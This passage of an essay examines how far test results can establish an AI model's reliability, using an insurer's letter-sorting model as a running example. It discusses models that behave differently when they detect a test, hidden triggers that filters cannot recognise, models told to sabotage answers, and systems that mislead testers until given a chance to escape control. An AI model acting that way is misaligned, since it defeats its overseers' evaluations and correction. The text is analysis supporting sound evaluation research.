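Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, all things being equal. But it is hard to know which situations are similar. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with apparent success in the United States, although Durán notes reports that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. But no one could have learned that the country would matter by counting good recommendations in American hospitals.

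A well-known case from pneumonia research shows how a correct prediction can mislead. A neural network trained to predict which patients would die ranked people with asthma as lower risk than average. This was true of the patients in its data because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered these patients' risk. More tests on past patients would only have confirmed the network's accuracy. Doctors could see the problem because they knew how hospitals treat people with asthma.

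Something similar could happen to the insurer. Suppose clerks stamp each letter with a department code after sorting it, and the tester takes 3,000 stamped letters from the archive. The model could get all of them right by reading the code, then fail on new letters, which have no stamp. A tester who suspected this could delete the codes and run the letters again without access to the model's internals, but the 3,000 correct answers would give them no reason to suspect it.

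### A map that passes every test

No finite number of tests can close this gap by itself. Let $T$ be the set of prompts that somebody has tested, and suppose the input-output map $f$ answers all of them correctly. We can define another map:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } T\\ \text{a wrong answer} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The map $g$ passes every test that $f$ passes and fails on everything else. Both maps give the test results $D$ the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

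$$\frac{P(f \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}$$

The test results do not change the relative odds of $f$ and $g$. One more test prompt would rule out $g$, but there is always another map that gets that prompt right too and fails on the rest. Any reason to believe in $f$ rather than $g$ must come from something other than the test results.

There is usually a good reason, since training on a large body of text tends to produce general patterns rather than 3,000 isolated right answers. But a milder version of $g$ is realistic, because a model that saw a public benchmark in training may do much worse on new questions of the same kind.

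For a claim about expected use, random sampling solves most of this problem, because nobody can construct $g$ without knowing which letters will be in the test. If the insurer freezes the model and then draws 3,000 letters at random, the usual 0.1% bound holds whatever the map. The insurer still has to assume that future letters will come from the same source and that the model responds to test letters as it does to live ones. Sampling cannot establish a claim about every prompt, because a map with a tiny failure rate can still fail badly on a particular string.

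Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the same reasoning to alignment, which here means that a model follows its intended norms in every possible interaction. If a model's behaviour can depend on any signal that correlates with being tested, two models may behave identically throughout an evaluation and differently elsewhere. Passing the evaluation doesn't distinguish between them, so a finite test cannot verify a property that is supposed to hold in every interaction. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find failures and put limits on behaviour under the tested conditions, which is all that a claim about a finite list of prompts requires.

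### The assumptions behind each inference

Each step from the insurer's test results to untested letters relies on an assumption, and some of these are easier to check than others.

The 0.1% bound applies to next year's letters only if they come from the same source as the test letters. The insurer can check how well such bounds would have held in the past by calculating one from one year's letters and comparing it with the next year's failure rate. Several successful comparisons would be good evidence, though relying on them still assumes that the coming year will be like the earlier ones. The insurer can also compare new letters with old ones by length, vocabulary and subject, but that detects only the changes somebody thought to measure.

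Extending a result from one wording to another requires smoothness, meaning that small changes to a letter rarely change its label. A random sample of rewrites can test whether this holds on average, but not whether it holds for every rewrite. If 20 words in a letter each have three possible forms, the letter has $3^{20}$ versions, or about 3.5 billion. Smoothness under one kind of change is also weak evidence of smoothness under another, as the difference between typos and paraphrases showed.

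Testers who forecast rare failures assume a regular pattern among the riskiest prompts. They can check that pattern only on sets of prompts small enough to measure, and a pattern that holds for sets of up to 10,000 letters may break down before the set reaches ten million.

Test results also carry over to use only if the model does not behave differently when it detects a test. A tester can add or remove a suspected clue and compare the results, but this covers only the clues somebody tries. The insurer can do better by choosing letters for its audit at random after the model has answered them in live use. The model's answers could not have depended on which letters would be audited, because nobody had chosen them yet. This removes the need for the assumption during the period audited, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

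No amount of outside checking is sure to be enough. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient external filter can recognise what triggers their harmful behaviour.

### Reliability within a bounded domain

It may be possible to show that a model is reliable for one kind of work, even if nobody can show that it is reliable everywhere. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that open-ended use keeps producing new kinds of failure, so no fixed list of remedies can cover it. Within a bounded "patch", such as contract review or customer support, they expect the same few kinds of failure to recur, so a team can find and fix them. A patch has set inputs, formats, users, knowledge sources, acceptance standards, policies,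 workflow length and time period. If any of these changes enough, the list of possible failures changes too.

The negative half of the argument is weaker than it looks. Its premise is that there is an endless series of failures in which any finite set of remedies that covers the earlier failures misses the next one, and its conclusion is that no finite set covers them all. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves call this a definitional result. Taken literally, the premise is also very hard to satisfy. If any remedy works for the new failure, a team can add it to the old set, and the larger set is still finite and covers the new failure as well as the earlier ones. The premise can therefore hold only if remedies interfere with one another or if some failure has no remedy.

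The conclusion is also about a guarantee against every kind of failure, not the failure rate. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that the uncovered kinds could be so rare that together they hardly matter. A model could therefore have a very low failure rate even in open-ended use.

The positive half comes with a formula. Suppose a model gets a difficult decision wrong with probability $e$, its failures fall into $C$ kinds, and the team wants to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the $m$ most common kinds account for a share $\ln m/\ln C$ of the errors, and that each remedy completely removes one kind. After $m$ remedies, the remaining error is $e(1-\ln m/\ln C)$. Setting this to at most $\varepsilon$ gives

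$$m \geq C^{\,1-\varepsilon/e}$$

They use 17 kinds as an example, because *ErrorAtlas*, a survey of failures by 83 models, sorted them into 17 categories. The formula then gives these results:

| Target | Kinds to eliminate, out of 17 |
|---|---:|
| Half the original error | 5 |
| One tenth | 13 |
| One hundredth | 17 |

So the early gains take little work, but an insurer that wants to cut misfiled letters from one in 100 to one in 1,000 has to eliminate 13 of the 17 kinds of error completely. *ErrorAtlas* reports that existing remedies address 13 of its categories, some only partly. The other four include misread instructions and cases where the user wanted something different, which probably resemble a misfiled letter more than an arithmetic mistake does.

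Longer answers are harder still, as Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge. If a reply to a customer involves 20 difficult decisions and must be entirely correct 99.9% of the time, each decision can be wrong only about 0.005% of the time. Reaching that rate from 1% again requires all 17 remedies, according to the formula.

All this depends on whether the list of failures in a patch is short. Much of the evidence comes from counting the labels researchers use for failures. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, two labels covered 86% of the failures by 14 models. But one of them, AssertionError, accounted for 64%, and on this benchmark it generally means that the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Many unrelated mistakes can cause this, and no single remedy fixes them all. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish such labels from the underlying kinds of failure, and say that nobody has measured how closely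 the two correspond.

Nobody has published a curve showing how many new kinds of failure testers find as they collect more failures. If the number of kinds grows logarithmically with the number of failures, as Arbuzov and colleagues propose, finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many failures. An insurer that has studied 60 misfiled letters would need about 900. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, clerks would have to check about 900,000 randomly chosen letters to find that many.

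The researchers say that they are assuming the list is finite. The insurer can fix its instruction and its 12 labels, but a customer can write anything in a letter. The proposal is strongest where ordinary software can do the checking. Of the 28 results on remedies that Arbuzov and colleagues collected, seven concern remedies that eliminate a type of error by construction, for instance by preventing the model from producing an invalid format. The insurer's check for the 12 permitted labels is of this kind, but a misfiled letter still passes it because the wrong label is also a permitted one.

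A narrow domain still helps the insurer because it is easier to sample and because a failure that recurs is worth fixing. But the insurer needs a fresh random sample to find out whether the fixes worked.

### What looking inside adds

Activations have helped in the search for rare harmful answers, and they might also help predict which ordinary answers are wrong. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) tested whether outputs could do this as well.

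They asked the model a question, then asked it around 50 yes-or-no questions about its answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They recorded the probability of "yes" for each and trained a linear classifier to predict from those probabilities whether the original answer was right. For comparison, they also trained linear classifiers on the model's activations at the last token and on its probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

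On open-ended questions, the follow-up method often predicted correctness best, even compared with the classifiers that had internal access. On closed-ended questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, it was usually best only among the methods without that access. The researchers also tested it on school mathematics problems, where they had no activations for comparison. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.75 and 0.55 for the best alternative.

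This doesn't show that outputs contain more information than activations. The follow-up answers come from the model's internal calculations. The classifier on activations was also simple, and its input was a much longer list of numbers, which makes it easier to fit coincidences in the training examples. Sam and colleagues credit their method's good performance on new data to its small number of features. The models are now old, and a more thorough analysis of a model's internals might have done better.

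The method is expensive for the insurer. Asking 50 follow-up questions, each with the whole letter included, would add $800,000 a year in input charges at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, before any discount for repeated text. GPT-6 Astra gives no token probabilities, so the insurer would have to ask it each question several times to estimate the chance of a "yes".

Sam and colleagues also used follow-up questions to detect hidden instructions. They told models to answer questions incorrectly or to put bugs into code, and trained classifiers to tell these models from normal ones. The classifiers were right 87% and 93% of the time on the question-answering task, and 99% and 100% on code. But training them required labelled examples of both kinds of model, which a tester looking for an unknown fault doesn't have.

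In 2024, Wu and Hilton found that, for very rare outputs from small models, searching for prompts that produce the output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal values. Their search also used the weights, so the result doesn't show that outputs alone are enough. In later work by Parulekar and Liu, splitting the problem into stages inside the model did better than searching through prompts.

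Internal signals need testing as well, because they are open to the same doubts as the model's track record. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that usually appears when the model misfiles a letter. They know what the pattern means only because they compared it with labelled letters. It may mean something else on next year's letters, or it may not appear when the model fails in a new way.

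Santos-Grueiro argues that verifying alignment requires information beyond inputs and outputs. In principle, the weights provide it, because together with the decoding settings they determine the entire input-output map, so $f$ and $g$ must have different weights. But somebody would have to work out from billions of numbers that $g$ fails outside the test. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, although people can do it for the few lines of code that check the label. Access to the weights would give the insurer better places to look for failures, but no guarantee that it had found them all.

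### Predicting what the model will do

People can learn a good deal about a model without examining its internals. In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, Buck (2022) compares research on internals to neuroscience and argues that more people should do the equivalent of psychology, which would involve spending a lot of time with a model, changing a text to see how its predictions change, and looking for natural-seeming prompts that make it behave strangely. This could also show people who study the internals which behaviours need explaining. Buck includes such work among the methods for preventing AI systems from deceiving people, but would not rely on it to solve the whole problem.

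One can test an investigator's understanding by asking for predictions. Before running a new batch, the insurer's tester could write down an expected failure rate for each kind of letter, such as 5% for complaints that enclose an old cancellation. With 300 such letters, the tester should see about 15 failures. If there are two or 40, the tester has misunderstood something. Repeatedly making accurate predictions for kinds of letter that nobody had tried before would be evidence that the tester knows which conditions matter, which an ordinary track record does not provide.

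A much stricter test, proposed in 2023, would require developers to predict a model's next-token probabilities on hundreds of unfamiliar prompts before release, without running the model. The proposer doubted that anyone could yet do this even for a two-layer model with about six million parameters. They have since withdrawn the idea because they no longer believe that pretraining alone produces models that deceive their developers. Passing the test would have been impressive evidence that developers understood their model, but a few hundred prompts could still miss a rare trigger.

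In an essay on giving advanced AI systems safe motivations, the philosopher Carlsmith considers cases where even one failure would be unacceptable. He calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test a system on safe inputs, where bad behaviour would do limited harm. But they can't test it in a situation where it has a real opportunity to do something catastrophic, such as escaping human control, because a failure in the test would itself be the catastrophe. They have to rely on the system in that situation anyway, so they have to infer how it will behave there from how it behaves on safe inputs.

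Carlsmith doesn't think the lack of a direct test makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. People mostly judge one another by behaviour, and researchers can study an AI system's behaviour far more thoroughly than a person's, with huge numbers of controlled experiments at low cost. He suggests that we may soon be able to trust an AI system of roughly human ability more than a human to refuse an opportunity to take over the world.

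Behavioural evidence is weakest against a system that is trying to mislead its testers. A system that does this well enough behaves just like a safe one until it gets a real opportunity to misbehave. Carlsmith therefore wants to combine behavioural experiments with tools that make a system's reasoning easier to inspect, although he doubts that research on internals will soon be exhaustive enough to rule out everything important. He also points out that the system has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, not on every possible one.

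The insurer is in an easier position. If the model files a complaint letter as a cancellation and a clerk misses the mistake, the customer may be without cover for a while, but the insurer can reinstate the policy and add the letter to its tests.
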